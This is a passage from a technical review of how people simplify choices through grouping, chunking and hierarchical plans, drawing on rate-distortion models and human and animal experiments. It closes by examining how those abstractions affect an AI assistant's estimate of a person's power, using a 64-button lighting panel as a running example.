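The same tradeoff arises when a person has to choose many actions in a row, as in finding a route. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) simulated an agent crossing a grid of 16 cells with obstacles. The agent could switch from a fine map of the grid to a coarse one, on which each cell covered a block of four. It lost 0.55 units for each move on the fine map and 0.15 for each move on the coarse one. It also lost about 2 units for switching to the coarse map and 1 for switching back. It gained 2 units for reaching the goal and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle.

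With no limit on processing, the agent stayed on the fine map, and its route had a value of −4.22. This was partly because switching maps would not have reduced the penalty much, if at all. Crossing the fine map from corner to corner takes at least six moves, with a total penalty of 3.3. Switching to the coarse map, making two moves there and switching back carries about the same penalty and leaves the agent in a random cell of the last block. As Larsson and colleagues lowered β, the agent began to plan on the coarse map and to choose the same action in many different places. The value was still −4.33 at β = 0.5 but fell to −10.5 at β = 0.05.

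The simulation also shows how much a good default helps. At β = 0.5, the value was −7.39 when the agent had to keep the default it was given and −4.33 when it could adjust the default to suit its own behaviour. At β = 100 the two versions did equally well, since an agent that can process almost anything has little need of a good default.

However, Larsson and colleagues drew the coarse cells themselves and set a lower penalty for coarse moves from the outset, on the grounds that a coarse map takes less processing. The simulation shows when an agent would use a coarse map it is given, but not that the agent would have devised those cells or that planning with them would take less effort.

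### Finding the groups, and how many

Blahut-Arimoto finds the best solution in the one-step model, but Genewein and colleagues had no proof that their two-step procedure does the same, and its results sometimes depended on where it started. For example, when refining takes slightly less effort than sorting, the best solution skips the sorting step, but the procedure sometimes settled on a worse solution that used both. Gottwald and Braun partly solve this problem by updating one step at a time while holding the others fixed. Their procedure always converges, though possibly to a solution that is only better than its near neighbours.

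A more serious limitation is that the researchers set the number of groups by hand. In the medical simulation, that number determined whether the refining step did anything. Gottwald and Braun also chose from numbers fixed in advance, comparing a list of arrangements with up to three steps and ten decision-makers.

One method avoids both problems for one kind of grouping. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, consider a square map that an agent can divide into quarters, then divide any of the quarters again, and so on. Each division adds bits of detail for the agent to store and may add bits of relevant information, such as which cells are blocked. The agent minimises the detail minus β times the relevant information, so β here is the number of bits of detail that one relevant bit justifies.

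The method, called Q-tree search, starts with the smallest squares and works upwards, calculating whether dividing each square is worthwhile when any worthwhile divisions further down are included. A map of 16 cells, in which every quarter contains two blocked cells and two free ones, shows why it has to look so far ahead. Dividing the map into quarters adds 2 bits of detail but no relevant information, because the quarters all have the same mix. Dividing every quarter into its cells adds 2 more bits of detail and 1 relevant bit. The full set of divisions is worthwhile once β is above 4, but an agent that looked only one division ahead would never make the first.

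Q-tree search always finds the best set of divisions for a given β, and the number of groups follows from β. But it can only form square groups from this fixed scheme, and it deals with how to store a map, not how to act on one. Also, even someone who knows exactly how much relevant information an agent needs cannot always find a β that gives that amount. Suppose the agent needs half a bit of relevant information about the small map. The solution that uses the least detail is to divide only two of the quarters into cells, which takes 3 bits, but no value of β leads to it. When β is below 4, the search leaves the map whole, and when β is above 4, it divides everything. Larsson and colleagues prove that such gaps exist in every problem of this kind. On their test map, which had 128 cells on each side, zero was the only target they tried that the search could meet exactly.

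The number of groups a person actually uses is still an assumption in the two-step models. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a small, low-effort sorting step is the basic reason for hierarchies or one of several. They suggest that hierarchies may also adapt more easily, because the upper level might need to change little when circumstances change. For example, an owner who replaced all the lamps would have to learn new variants but could keep the same scenes.

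### Running a sequence as one action

Grouping actions over time saves effort in a similar way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reinforcement learning its standard framework for temporally extended actions. They define such an action as a closed-loop policy for acting over a period, meaning a rule that responds to events while it runs. Examples in an earlier paper with the same main title include picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city. A designer can specify these actions in advance, or the agent can learn them.

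Suppose leaving the house takes four steps, and at each step the owner has eight possible actions, all equally likely by default. Choosing one of eight actions takes 3 bits, so deciding every step separately takes 12 bits. An owner who has stored eight routines for leaving, and uses them equally often, needs only 3 bits to pick one, because the routine determines every step. This saves 9 bits each time but limits the owner to eight of the 4,096 possible sequences.

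The routine also keeps running if something changes partway through, such as a guest coming back into the room as the lights go off. A closed-loop routine can handle the events it has a response for, but the owner has to interrupt it for anything else. A later part of *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* addresses this problem, contrasting methods that treat extended actions as "opaque indivisible units" with methods that examine the steps within them and can interrupt them. An agent that uses the second kind of method can check at each step whether switching to something else would be better than continuing. Sutton and colleagues also include methods for learning about an extended action from fragments of its execution, so the agent can learn from attempts it abandons.

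Watching for changes takes attention, though usually much less than deciding every step. If there is a 5% chance of a change at each step, checking for one takes about 0.29 bits per step, or roughly 1.1 bits over four steps. The owner would need about 4 bits to leave the house, plus whatever it takes to choose again when the routine has to stop. If each bit of attention counts as a loss of 0.5 units, watching uses a little under 0.6 units each time. Something changes on about 19% of occasions, so watching is worthwhile only if continuing the routine on those occasions would lose the owner more than about 3 units. An owner with less at stake does better to run the routine without checking, even though this will sometimes leave a guest without light.

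Storing more routines would let the owner cover more circumstances, but it would also make each choice harder. Picking one of 64 equally used routines would take 6 bits instead of 3. Deciding which sequences are worth storing, when each one adds to the number the agent has to choose from, is called the "macro-utility problem". Sutton and colleagues do not commit to a solution.

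## Do people group and chunk in the way these models predict?

Psychologists were measuring chunks long before anyone modelled choice with rate-distortion theory. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reported that people can repeat back about seven items after one hearing, and that this limit barely depends on how much information each item carries. One man learned to rename binary digits in groups of five and could then repeat 40 digits. William Chase and Herbert Simon applied the idea to expertise in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. After one look, the master could put about 16 pieces back in place and the beginner about four, but the master lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon used the pauses between placements to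 identify chunks. Pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart tended to be related, for example because one defended another.

Miller found that a group of five binary digits takes up about one place in memory, the same as a single digit, although the group carries five bits and the digit carries one. This is awkward for the models if the same holds for choosing, because people would then be limited by the number of units they can handle, and bits are only a rough guide to that number. Researchers have since tested whether people simplify as the models predict, and a few have tested which resource people save by simplifying.

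### Leaning on familiar actions

Because the best default is a person's own average behaviour, someone with limited capacity should drift towards the actions they use most, even when those actions are no better than others. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested this prediction with 200 people recruited online. In each of three tasks, people saw one of three pictures at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each picture.

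In the first task, each picture had its own best key, and the other two keys were equally likely to give a reward. The pictures appeared equally often in the first version, while one picture appeared on 60% of trials in the second. Matching every picture to its best key requires a policy complexity of 1.58 bits in the first version and 1.37 in the second. People's policy complexity was about the same in both versions, but they earned more reward in the second. When they saw one of the rarer pictures, they also preferred the common picture's key to the other inferior key.

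That bias was small. Its effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people, was 0.25 for one of the rarer pictures and 0.15 for the other.

The bias was stronger in the second task, at 0.31 and 0.34. In that task, one key was a best response to all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had another equally good key. An ordinary learning model would use two equally good keys equally often, but people preferred the shared one. Pressing the shared key every time would have won every point with a policy complexity of zero bits. Policy complexity was lower than in a version where each picture had its own key, but only by 0.2 on the same scale, so most people probably did not come close to the simplest policy. They still had to discover that the shared key always worked, which is given in the model.

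The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Two of the three pictures shared a best key, and the third had its own. Under the shorter limit, policy complexity fell by 0.5, and people pressed the shared key more often for the third picture. The opposite mistake, pressing a less-used key for the first two pictures, did not become more common. If haste had made people press at random, both kinds of error should have increased.

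A habit of repeating frequently used keys could produce the same pattern. None of the rival models that Lai and Gershman tested predicts a preference for such keys, so outperforming them does not rule out habit. Lai and Gershman found that, among people with simple policies, those with a stronger bias gained more from the uneven mix of pictures in the first task (a correlation of 0.32). People with complex policies showed no such relation. This is consistent with people sensibly saving effort, but a mindless habit would also help when the most-used key is usually the right one.

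The experiment also gave stronger evidence that people compress than it did about what determines how much they compress. In one version of the model, a person has a fixed capacity. In another they aim for a certain level of reward, and in a third they do both. These versions fitted about equally well by the usual statistical score. Lai and Gershman preferred the combined version because it best reproduced how people's behaviour changed as they learned.

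They also re-analysed data from 40 people who had learned different numbers of pictures. If capacity is fixed, learning more pictures should leave less capacity for each and strengthen the bias. The bias appeared at every number of pictures, but it grew only slightly and unevenly as the number increased.

### The actions that come to mind

People can easily keep three keys in mind, but the owner of a 64-button panel probably thinks of only a few settings before choosing. Psychologists call those few a consideration set. Research on how people come up with options suggests that they first think of a few actions that are good in general, then compare how good each would be in the present situation. The owner may think of the reading and dinner settings every evening but never think of the one made for watching a storm.

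The models so far assume that the person knows every available action. Liu and Gershman's (2025) *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* adds consideration sets by removing some actions and finding the best policy for the rest. Liu and Gershman tested this model in a task with six images and seven keys. Each image had its own number key, which earned 1 point for that image and lost 0.18 for any other. The seventh key was safe and earned 0.2 for every image. Failing to respond in time lost 1 point. People first learned which key went with which image, then completed 96 trials at each of three deadlines (2, 1 and 0.5 seconds). Liu and Gershman recruited 101 people and excluded 26 who had missed at least 20 deadlines, leaving 75 for analysis.

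The payoffs show that a small consideration set and a simple policy are different limitations. Someone who always presses the safe key earns 0.2 per trial using no bits. Someone who recognises just one image, and presses the safe key for the other five, earns 0.33 using 0.65 bits. Using all six number keys and getting 59% of the images right also takes 0.65 bits, but earns 0.51. A person limited only in bits would therefore do better to use all six number keys and make more mistakes. If people use fewer keys instead, they are probably saving something else, such as the effort of keeping each key in mind.

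People did use fewer keys under shorter deadlines. They also pressed the safe key more often and had simpler policies. The number of keys people used correlated with the complexity of their policies at 0.67.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a person who uses only two keys can't have a policy complexity above 1 bit, while six keys allow almost 2.6 bits. Liu and Gershman therefore checked whether people were spread evenly over the range of complexity possible with the number of keys they used. People who used two, three, six or seven keys were not, and as the number of keys rose from two to six, people moved from the lower part of the range towards the upper part. This suggests that people raised the number of keys and policy complexity together, although the test could not rule out an even spread for four or five keys. The measure also counts only the keys people pressed, so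 it misses any they considered and rejected.

Another 13 of the 75 people fit neither account. They used six or seven keys with very simple policies and earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had poor knowledge of what each key was worth, and simulations with errors in that knowledge produced similar behaviour. So a person can fall short because they have learned the payoffs badly, even if neither bits nor the number of actions limits them. The main results held when these 13 people were excluded.

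Liu and Gershman also simulated an agent with 16 situations and 32 actions to see which actions are worth thinking of first. Favouring actions that are good on average helped most when the agent considered few actions and had a simple policy. It stopped helping when the agent corrected for how readily each action came to mind, because the correction steered it away from those good actions. As capacity runs out, the best policy gets closer to choosing the action that is best on average in every situation, which may explain why people who are distracted or hurried give more similar answers to different questions. An owner in a hurry may therefore use a new setting at once if it suits most evenings, but will gain little from one that is perfect only on rare evenings.

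### Learning a rule within a rule

Deciding in two steps requires a person to know which actions belong to which group. Li and Collins (2025), in *An algorithmic account for how humans efficiently learn, transfer, and compose*, studied how people learn such a structure. Their 1,026 participants opened pairs of nested treasure chests. The outer chest was gold or silver, the inner one was red or blue, and each chest had a set of four keys. The right key for the inner chest depended on the colours of both chests. Participants tried keys until one worked. The rules changed between blocks of trials without warning.

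Guessing among the four keys without repeating one takes 2.5 tries on average. A person who ignores the outer chest can learn that two of the keys go with a red inner chest, which brings the average down to 1.5. Only someone who uses the colours of both chests can reliably pick the right key first time. Li and Collins found that people relied early on on compressed policies, which use only one colour, and gradually moved to the full two-level rule. Their model starts with three candidate policies, one for each colour alone and one for both together, and gives more weight to whichever predicts success.

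Coarse groups also came before fine ones in the recommender simulation, but perhaps for a different reason. Someone new to the chests may ignore the outer colour because they have not yet learned that it matters, rather than to save effort. The reason matters in daily life because more time would help a person who is saving effort but not one who has never noticed the distinction.

Li and Collins also compared the two kinds of grouping directly. After training, they changed the rules so that some people could reuse groups of keys that went with the same inner chest, while others could reuse some of the sequences they had learned across the two chests. Everyone made more mistakes at first. The increase was smaller for people who could reuse groups than for people who could reuse sequences (p = 0.037), but the difference was significant in only one of the two samples when they were tested separately.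 People who could reuse sequences did not do detectably better than people for whom everything changed. Half of their old sequences no longer worked, so if they relied on them, they would have been wrong about as often as right.

These results come from the 591 people who learned best. Another 254 did well only on the inner chest, and their results pointed the same way. Li and Collins excluded 181 who did no better than chance. The modelling also suggested that people put the inner chest's colour at the top of their hierarchy. They used it to select a rule and then applied the outer chest's colour within that rule, even though they had seen the outer chest first.

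### Joining actions into sequences

In a familiar sequence, a person already knows a good deal about the next action from what they have just done, which the one-step model ignores. Lai (2024), in *Policy compression*, extended the model to cover this and called the result conditional policy compression. If H is what the person already has to go on, such as their last action, the quantity to keep small is

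I(W; A | H),

the information that the situation adds about the action once H is known.

Suppose a screen shows the letters A, B, C and D, and a person presses the matching key for each. The letters come in two units, ABC and D, which are equally likely each time. Every letter is then equally common, so a person who waits to see each one processes 2 bits per press. A person who knows the pattern needs no information after pressing A or B, and 1 bit after C or D to find out which unit is next. Half of the presses follow C or D, so the average is 0.5 bits per press. The person still presses every key correctly, so chunking can reduce policy complexity without any loss of reward. Lai reports experiments in which people used such patterns to reduce their mental load.

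*Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with exactly this sequence. One group practised with the units ABC and D, a second with AB, C and D, and a third with four independent letters. People in the first group must process at least 0.5 bits per press, compared with about 1.2 in the second and 2 in the third. Before and after this practice, all three groups worked through a different sequence, in which B usually followed A and C usually followed B.

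Wu and colleagues sorted each person's reaction times into fast, slow and very slow, and counted a slower press followed by a run of fast ones as a chunk. During practice, the groups with AB in their sequence made far more AB chunks than the group with independent letters, but they had also seen AB far more often. The sequence that all three groups shared gives a fairer comparison. There, the increase in AB chunks was about seven larger for each of the two groups that had practised the pair, and the increase in ABC chunks was about five larger for the group that had practised all three letters. The group that had practised only AB became relatively slow at moving from B to C, as expected if their chunk ended at B.

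If people run ABC as a unit, their reaction times for B and C should become more alike, but this measure did not reliably show the predicted change in the group that had practised ABC. Wu and colleagues suggest that people sped up by different amounts on the two letters. They also acknowledge that the first experiment could reflect simple association between letters that often appear together. They kept 122 of the 142 people they recruited, but the statistics for several tests appear to include all 142.

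Their second experiment asked whether people chunk even when it leads to mistakes. Everyone practised the uncertain sequence, in which B followed A 90% of the time and C followed B 70% of the time. Someone who treats AB as a unit after seeing A will be right nine times in ten, and someone who treats ABC as a unit will be right 63% of the time. Wu and colleagues' model joins two units when doing so lowers

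w × (average reaction time) + (1 − w) × (error rate),

where w is the weight on speed. As w rises, the model forms longer chunks and begins to treat likely transitions as certain.

Wu and colleagues told and paid one group to be fast, even at the risk of mistakes, and the other to be accurate. When both groups later had the same instructions again, the people who had practised for speed used more of the common two- and three-letter chunks, and their reaction times better fitted the model's more certain version of the sequence. Association alone does not explain this, because both groups had practised with the same kind of sequence. The 90 people in the analysis were a selected group, because Wu and colleagues had dropped 13 from the fast group for being too slow and 10 from the accurate group for making too many errors.

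The second experiment is the closest lab equivalent of running a routine without checking whether anything has changed. People under time pressure were more willing to take that risk, and they kept taking it after the pressure was gone. An owner who learned to leave the house in a rush might keep switching off the hall light while a guest is still inside, even on days with plenty of time.

### Why chunks stop growing

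Measured in bits, a chunk looks better the longer it is, as long as the sequence is predictable. But a long chunk of movement is harder to plan than several short ones, because the number of ways to carry out a movement multiplies with every step the plan covers. *Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off* (Ramkumar, Acuna and colleagues, 2016) studied this difficulty in two monkeys. Each monkey repeated the same sequence of ten joystick movements for 51 days, moving out to five targets and returning to the centre after each one. One monkey completed 41,865 trials and the other 28,951.

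Ramkumar and colleagues treated the movements between two stops as one chunk, and assumed that planning a chunk of n movements takes effort proportional to eⁿ. On that assumption, ten separate movements take 27 units of effort, two chunks of five take 297, and a single chunk of ten takes about 22,000. Longer chunks make the animal's movement smoother, but the gain gets smaller as chunks get longer, so running all ten movements together may never be worth the effort.

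Over the 51 days, the monkeys' movements became 50% to 90% smoother, and they stopped less often. Neither monkey came to perform the sequence as a single chunk. On a logarithmic scale, their planning effort stayed at 50% to 60% of what one chunk would have taken, about the level of two chunks of five. One monkey first made its movements smoother without planning further ahead and only later moved to more demanding chunks, while the other improved with no appreciable increase in planning effort. The chunks also varied a good deal from trial to trial, even late in training, so a chunk may not be a fully fixed unit.

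The exponential formula is an assumption about a new movement, and Ramkumar and colleagues could not measure the effort that practice saves. Two monkeys moving a joystick are also very different from a person choosing what to do. But the study shows that "chunking reduces effort" can mean two opposite things, since a person makes fewer decisions by joining steps together but does less planning by keeping them separate.

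*Chunking of Control* (Farooqui, Gezici and Manly, 2023) describes the popular view that people divide long tasks into parts because they can't hold everything relevant in mind at once. It argues that control is also limited, because people also divide long tasks that put no strain on working memory. If so, a person would still need to break a long task into parts even if an assistant remembered every step for them.

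### Dividing up a plan

Solway, Diuk and colleagues, in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), pointed out that a hierarchy helps planning only if it divides tasks in the right places. A practised route to the front door is useful on every trip out of the house, whereas one to a particular cupboard is useful on few errands and still adds to the routines a person has to choose from. Four experiments suggested that people find good divisions without being told to. The best hierarchy in this theory is also the one that gives the shortest description of good behaviour, which connects the theory to compression.

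Carlos Correa and colleagues proposed in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) that people instead divide a task in ways that make planning easier without losing much performance. They asked 806 people about subgoals in 30 networks of connected places. The answers fit this account better than they fit two rival theories, but they best fit a simple rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. The planning account explains why the rule works, but people may follow it without weighing planning effort against performance.

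Subgoals and pauses are indirect evidence of how someone has organised a plan. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, got more direct evidence by having people write their plans as programs. Participants guided a robot around a grid to switch on lights, using five basic instructions such as "walk" and "turn left". They could also define up to four subroutines, which are named sequences of instructions that a program can reuse. In one task, the robot had to take 18 actions, which included the same four-step sequence three times. A person who made this sequence a subroutine could write the whole program in 13 instructions.

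The analysis covered 171 people with little or no training in programming, who each worked on ten such tasks. Those who wrote the shortest program for a task received a bonus of $0.40, and others received less. People favoured short programs and programs that made the robot take few actions, but they reused subroutines more than either preference could explain. When two programs had the same length and the same number of actions, people tended to write the one that used a single subroutine more times.

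Correa and colleagues explained this with a model in which each use of a subroutine makes the next use more likely. If a program has already called subroutines n times, and n_k of those calls were to subroutine k, the probability that the next call is to k is

n_k / (n + α),

and the probability of creating a new one is α / (n + α). With α = 1, a subroutine that accounts for all of the first three calls has a 75% chance of being the fourth. This model predicted people's programs better than one based on program length alone.

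The result counts against the simplest form of compression, in which people look only for the shortest description. It is weaker evidence about how people plan in their heads, because participants earned a bonus for short programs and the interface encouraged them to define subroutines. Correa and colleagues also edited 52% of the programs before the analysis, replacing repeated instructions with an existing subroutine wherever possible and removing subroutines that a program called only once. They built the models' alternative programs in a similar way, so the comparison between models is reasonably fair, but the edited programs show more reuse than people's original programs did.

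### What are people saving?

Even if people save bits, they may not treat every bit alike. The models in the earlier sections assume that each further bit reduces utility by the same amount. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) compared several ways in which a mental penalty might depend on policy complexity. A quadratic penalty, which quadruples when the number of bits doubles, fitted people's behaviour best.

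The difference matters for grouping. At a fixed 0.3 units per bit, the owner with 16 kinds of evening did best by matching the lights to the exact kind. Suppose instead that the first bit still takes 0.3 units but the total grows with the square of the number of bits. Matching the exact kind then takes 4 bits and 4.8 units, which is more than the lights are worth. Matching the category has a net value of 1.0, and matching the super-category has a net value of 1.3, the highest of the four policies. A person for whom the total grows this way would therefore group more coarsely than someone would expect from watching them make easy choices.

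A quadratic cost could be enough to make deciding in two steps worthwhile. If it applies to each decision separately, one 6-bit decision costs 36 times as much as a one-bit decision, while two 3-bit decisions together cost 18 times as much. This advantage does not depend on a lower cost for the first step or on a stored default. But it disappears if the cost depends on the total number of bits across both steps, and the quadratic fit alone does not show which is right.

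The experiments on familiar keys can't show the shape of the cost, meaning how it grows with the number of bits. As long as cost depends only on the number of bits and rises with it, a person should always choose the policy that earns the most for the bits they use, and the shape affects only how many bits that is. To find the shape, researchers have to change the stakes and measure how much more complex people's policies become. Doubling every payoff should increase complexity less for someone whose costs rise steeply.

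It is well established that people simplify when time is short, as the results with familiar keys, consideration sets and chunks showed. Researchers still disagree about what people are minimising when they do this, and the proposed measures give different results even for a ten-step routine for leaving the house. Measured in bits, the routine takes almost no effort once it has begun, because each step determines the next. By Ramkumar and colleagues' measure, planning all ten steps as one movement is the hardest way to do it. If program length is what matters, the routine is worth storing only if it replaces enough separate instructions. If the limit is on control, people would break the routine up even if they remembered it perfectly.

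## How do a person's abstractions change an estimate of their options?

An assistant that measured empowerment would assign the 64-button panel 6 bits regardless of who was using it. To estimate what a particular owner can do, the assistant also needs a model of how the owner chooses and a list of the outcomes the owner might want. Abstractions can affect both. An owner who picks a scene and then a variant makes different mistakes from one who scans 64 buttons, and an owner who thinks only in scenes may want eight lighting outcomes instead of 64. The measure of power that Heitzig and Potham propose can account for both effects and measure their size.

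### Counting goals by how reliably a person attains them

In this measure, a goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the dinner lights are on. The assistant doesn't guess which goal the person has. It takes each possible goal in turn and works out how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. The result, C, is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the episode has ended without it. Otherwise

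C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)],

where s is the present state, g is the goal and s′ is the next state. The factor γ is a little below 1 and discounts for delay. The average, E, runs over what the person would do in pursuit of the goal, mistakes included. C is therefore the discounted probability that a fallible person attains the goal.

Individual power combines these probabilities across all possible goals:

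I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ.

If a person can attain k goals for certain and without delay, their power is log₂ k bits. A flawless owner of the panel has 6 bits of power, the same as their empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. Renaming goals or adding a goal the person can't attain leaves power unchanged. Power rises when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. For example, with ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The logarithm comes from the axiom that powers add when a person faces two situations that don't affect each other and behaves independently in them.

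The axioms do not fix ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. With ζ = 2, a person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log₂ k bits, and a person who gets one of k equally likely outcomes whatever they do has −log₂ k bits. This symmetry is mathematically tidy but has no bearing on how much people value reliability.

### How long should a list be?

Suppose the assistant offers a list of k settings and the owner wants one of them. The right setting has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. Heitzig and Potham assume that the owner picks each setting with a probability proportional to exp(βU). This is the default-policy formula again, with the same default probability for every setting. The owner picks the right one with probability

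C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

and with no discount for time their power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C.

Each added setting gives the owner one more goal they could attain, and one more wrong button to press when they want something else. Power peaks where these two effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best length is

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 settings. Heitzig and Potham conclude that an assistant using their measure would avoid overwhelming people with choices, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

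The cited work gives only the general formula. The figures for the lighting panel are worked examples that use β = 3, ζ = 2 and, unless stated otherwise, no discount for time. With all 64 settings in one list, the owner picks the right one 24% of the time and has 1.9 bits of power, compared with 53% and 2.4 bits for a list of 19. The exact length matters little, since any list of 10 to 36 settings comes within 0.15 bits of the best. β matters much more. The best length is about 6 settings at β = 2 and about 54 at β = 4, so an assistant that misjudged how carefully someone chooses could offer a list that is far too long or too short.

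Shortening the list can also leave the owner worse off. The 53% applies only to settings still on the list. If the owner wants each of the 64 settings equally often, they get what they want 16% of the time with the short list and 24% with the full panel. Shortening the list still raises power because ζ = 2 gives more weight to 19 fairly reliable goals than to 64 unreliable ones. With ζ = 1, every added setting would raise power slightly, towards a ceiling of 4.3 bits, so there would be no best length.

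So the advice to shorten the list depends on the preference for reliability. It makes sense if the owner rarely wants the other 45 settings, but the measure weights all goals equally, so the assistant can't use it to choose which 19 to keep. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could weight the goals by its beliefs about what the person wants. This would help, but it would bring back some of the guessing about goals that their approach was meant to avoid.

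### Eight scenes of eight

Grouping the settings seems to work much better than shortening the list. Suppose the owner first picks one of eight scenes and then one of its eight variants, with β = 3 each time. They pick correctly 74% of the time at each step, so they get the exact setting 55% of the time and have 4.3 bits of power. This more than doubles their success rate while keeping every setting available.

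Most of this gain comes from extra thinking. With one list of 64, the owner's choice carries only about 0.7 bits of information about the setting they want. Each eight-way choice carries 1.45 bits, so the two steps carry 2.9, or an average of 2.5 if an owner who has opened the wrong scene presses something at random. An owner who put 2.9 bits into a single list of 64 would get the right setting 64% of the time, and one who put in 2.5 bits would get it 58% of the time, both better than the 55% from grouping. An owner who divided the original 0.7 bits equally between the two steps would succeed only about 16% of the time.

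One eight-way choice gives 2.14 bits of power, and the estimate of 4.3 bits doubles that by applying the additivity axiom to the scene and the variant. This assumes that they are separate situations in which the owner's behaviour is independent. The assumption fails for someone with a fixed amount of attention for the lights, because attention given to the scene leaves less for the variant.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the owner values a scene before opening it. The 55% figure assumes that the owner tries as hard to find the right scene as if that were the whole task. A version of the measure in an appendix to Heitzig and Potham's paper fits this assumption, because the person in it aims at the next state on the way to the goal. In the first version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the person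 instead weighs each action by the chance of later success. The right scene is then worth only 0.74, because the owner may still pick the wrong variant. The owner therefore chooses the right scene 57% of the time, which lowers overall success to 42% and power to 3.5 bits.

Genewein and colleagues' two-step model also subtracts the effort of choosing within a scene from that scene's value. For the right scene, this reduces the value from 0.74 to 0.41. The owner now picks the right scene 33% of the time and succeeds 24% of the time, exactly as with one list, because splitting a choice gives no advantage when effort counts equally in both steps.

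| How the owner chooses among 64 settings | Gets the right setting | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One list, 0.7 bits processed | 24% | 1.9 bits |
| Scenes, each step treated as a task of its own | 55% | 4.3 bits |
| Scenes, valued by the chance of later success | 42% | 3.5 bits |
| Scenes, valued by that chance minus later effort | 24% | 1.9 bits |
| One list, 2.9 bits processed | 64% | 4.7 bits |

An assistant that used the wrong row could make the panel tiresome to use. Suppose the owner instead answers six yes-or-no questions, each treated as a separate task with β = 3. They succeed 75% of the time and have 5.2 bits of power. Valuing each answer by the chance of later success still gives 64% and 4.7 bits. An assistant that maximised power calculated either way would replace the panel with a questionnaire. The measure penalises the extra steps only through the time discount, which at γ = 0.99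 lowers power by 0.03 bits per step, far too little to prevent the replacement. If the owner's choices also reflected the effort still to come, the questionnaire would do no better than the list.

People might still have more attention for two small choices than for one large one, in which case grouping can help even if they choose less carefully at the second step. With β = 3 for the scene, the owner does better than with one list as long as β for the variant is above about 1.2. With β = 1.5 for the variant, they succeed 29% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. But if the owner has to halve β at both steps, success falls to 15% and power to 0.6 bits. Grouping therefore helps only if the owner has enough attention left for the second step. An assistant can't infer this from the menu's layout, so it would need to measure it.

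The same assumption appears in Heitzig and Potham's argument that an assistant should ask for confirmation. In their example, a person orders one of two things and has a 10% chance of making a mistake each time they give or confirm the order. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to ask once, which by their formula raises the discounted chance of success from 89% to 96%. Asking helps because a mistake in the order doesn't make a mistake in the confirmation more likely. But an owner who has mistaken the evening for a film night will probably confirm the film lighting too.

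### Which outcomes count as different?

Abstractions also affect the list of goals. If an owner who wants dinner lighting would accept any of the eight dinner settings, the assistant should count one dinner goal instead of eight. Merging the 64 settings into eight scenes limits power to at most 3 bits, however well the owner chooses.

Merging goals lowers the cap on the estimate but can still raise the estimate itself. With 64 separate goals and one list, the owner with β = 3 had 1.9 bits of power. With eight goals and the same buttons, the same owner has 2.1 bits, because eight of the 64 buttons now count as right and the owner succeeds 74% of the time. Merging the goals raises the estimate when β is below about 3.2 and lowers it when β is higher. For an owner who makes no mistakes, the estimate falls from 6 bits to 3.

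An assistant could also count both kinds of goal, since an owner may sometimes want any dinner lighting and at other times one particular dinner setting. The axiom for the set of goals requires only that every state satisfy at least one of them, so goals may overlap. With all 72 goals, the estimate for β = 3 is 3.0 bits, compared with the earlier estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 bits, although neither the room nor the owner has changed. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version avoids this double counting by having each course of events satisfy exactly one goal, but someone must then decide how fine the goals should be.

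Heitzig and Potham warn that the set of goals can distort the measure, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others. A manufacturer could exploit this by splitting one dinner setting into 50 shades that nobody can tell apart. The rule that unattainable goals add nothing does not prevent this, because the owner can attain every shade. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise note that a different set of goals gives different numbers, and that a robot which maximises such a measure can exploit the choice of goals.

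As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham consider making every state in the assistant's model of the world a goal. The assistant then has no separate list of goals to manipulate, but whoever decides how finely the model divides up the world also decides how many goals there are. Their 2025 version advised against using single states as goals, because these seem too specific and behave badly when someone refines the model. Using every state also counts passing through a menu as reaching a goal. If being on the "dinner" page and leaving the lights as they are both count as goals, the power of the owner with eight scenes rises from 4.3 to 4.6 bits.

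The same choice arises with empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines a "sensor" as whatever selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control, so whoever specifies the sensor decides which outcomes count.

The owner's behaviour gives some evidence about which outcomes they treat as different. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it aliasing when different goals lead to the same behaviour. In their simulations, which had five goals and eight actions, at least two goals shared a best action in 33% of states. They prove that the number of different behaviours a person shows limits how much an observer can learn about the person's goal. An owner who always presses the same button for a given scene has eight behaviours, so watching the owner reveals at most 3 bits about their goal, whatever list of goals the assistant started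 with.

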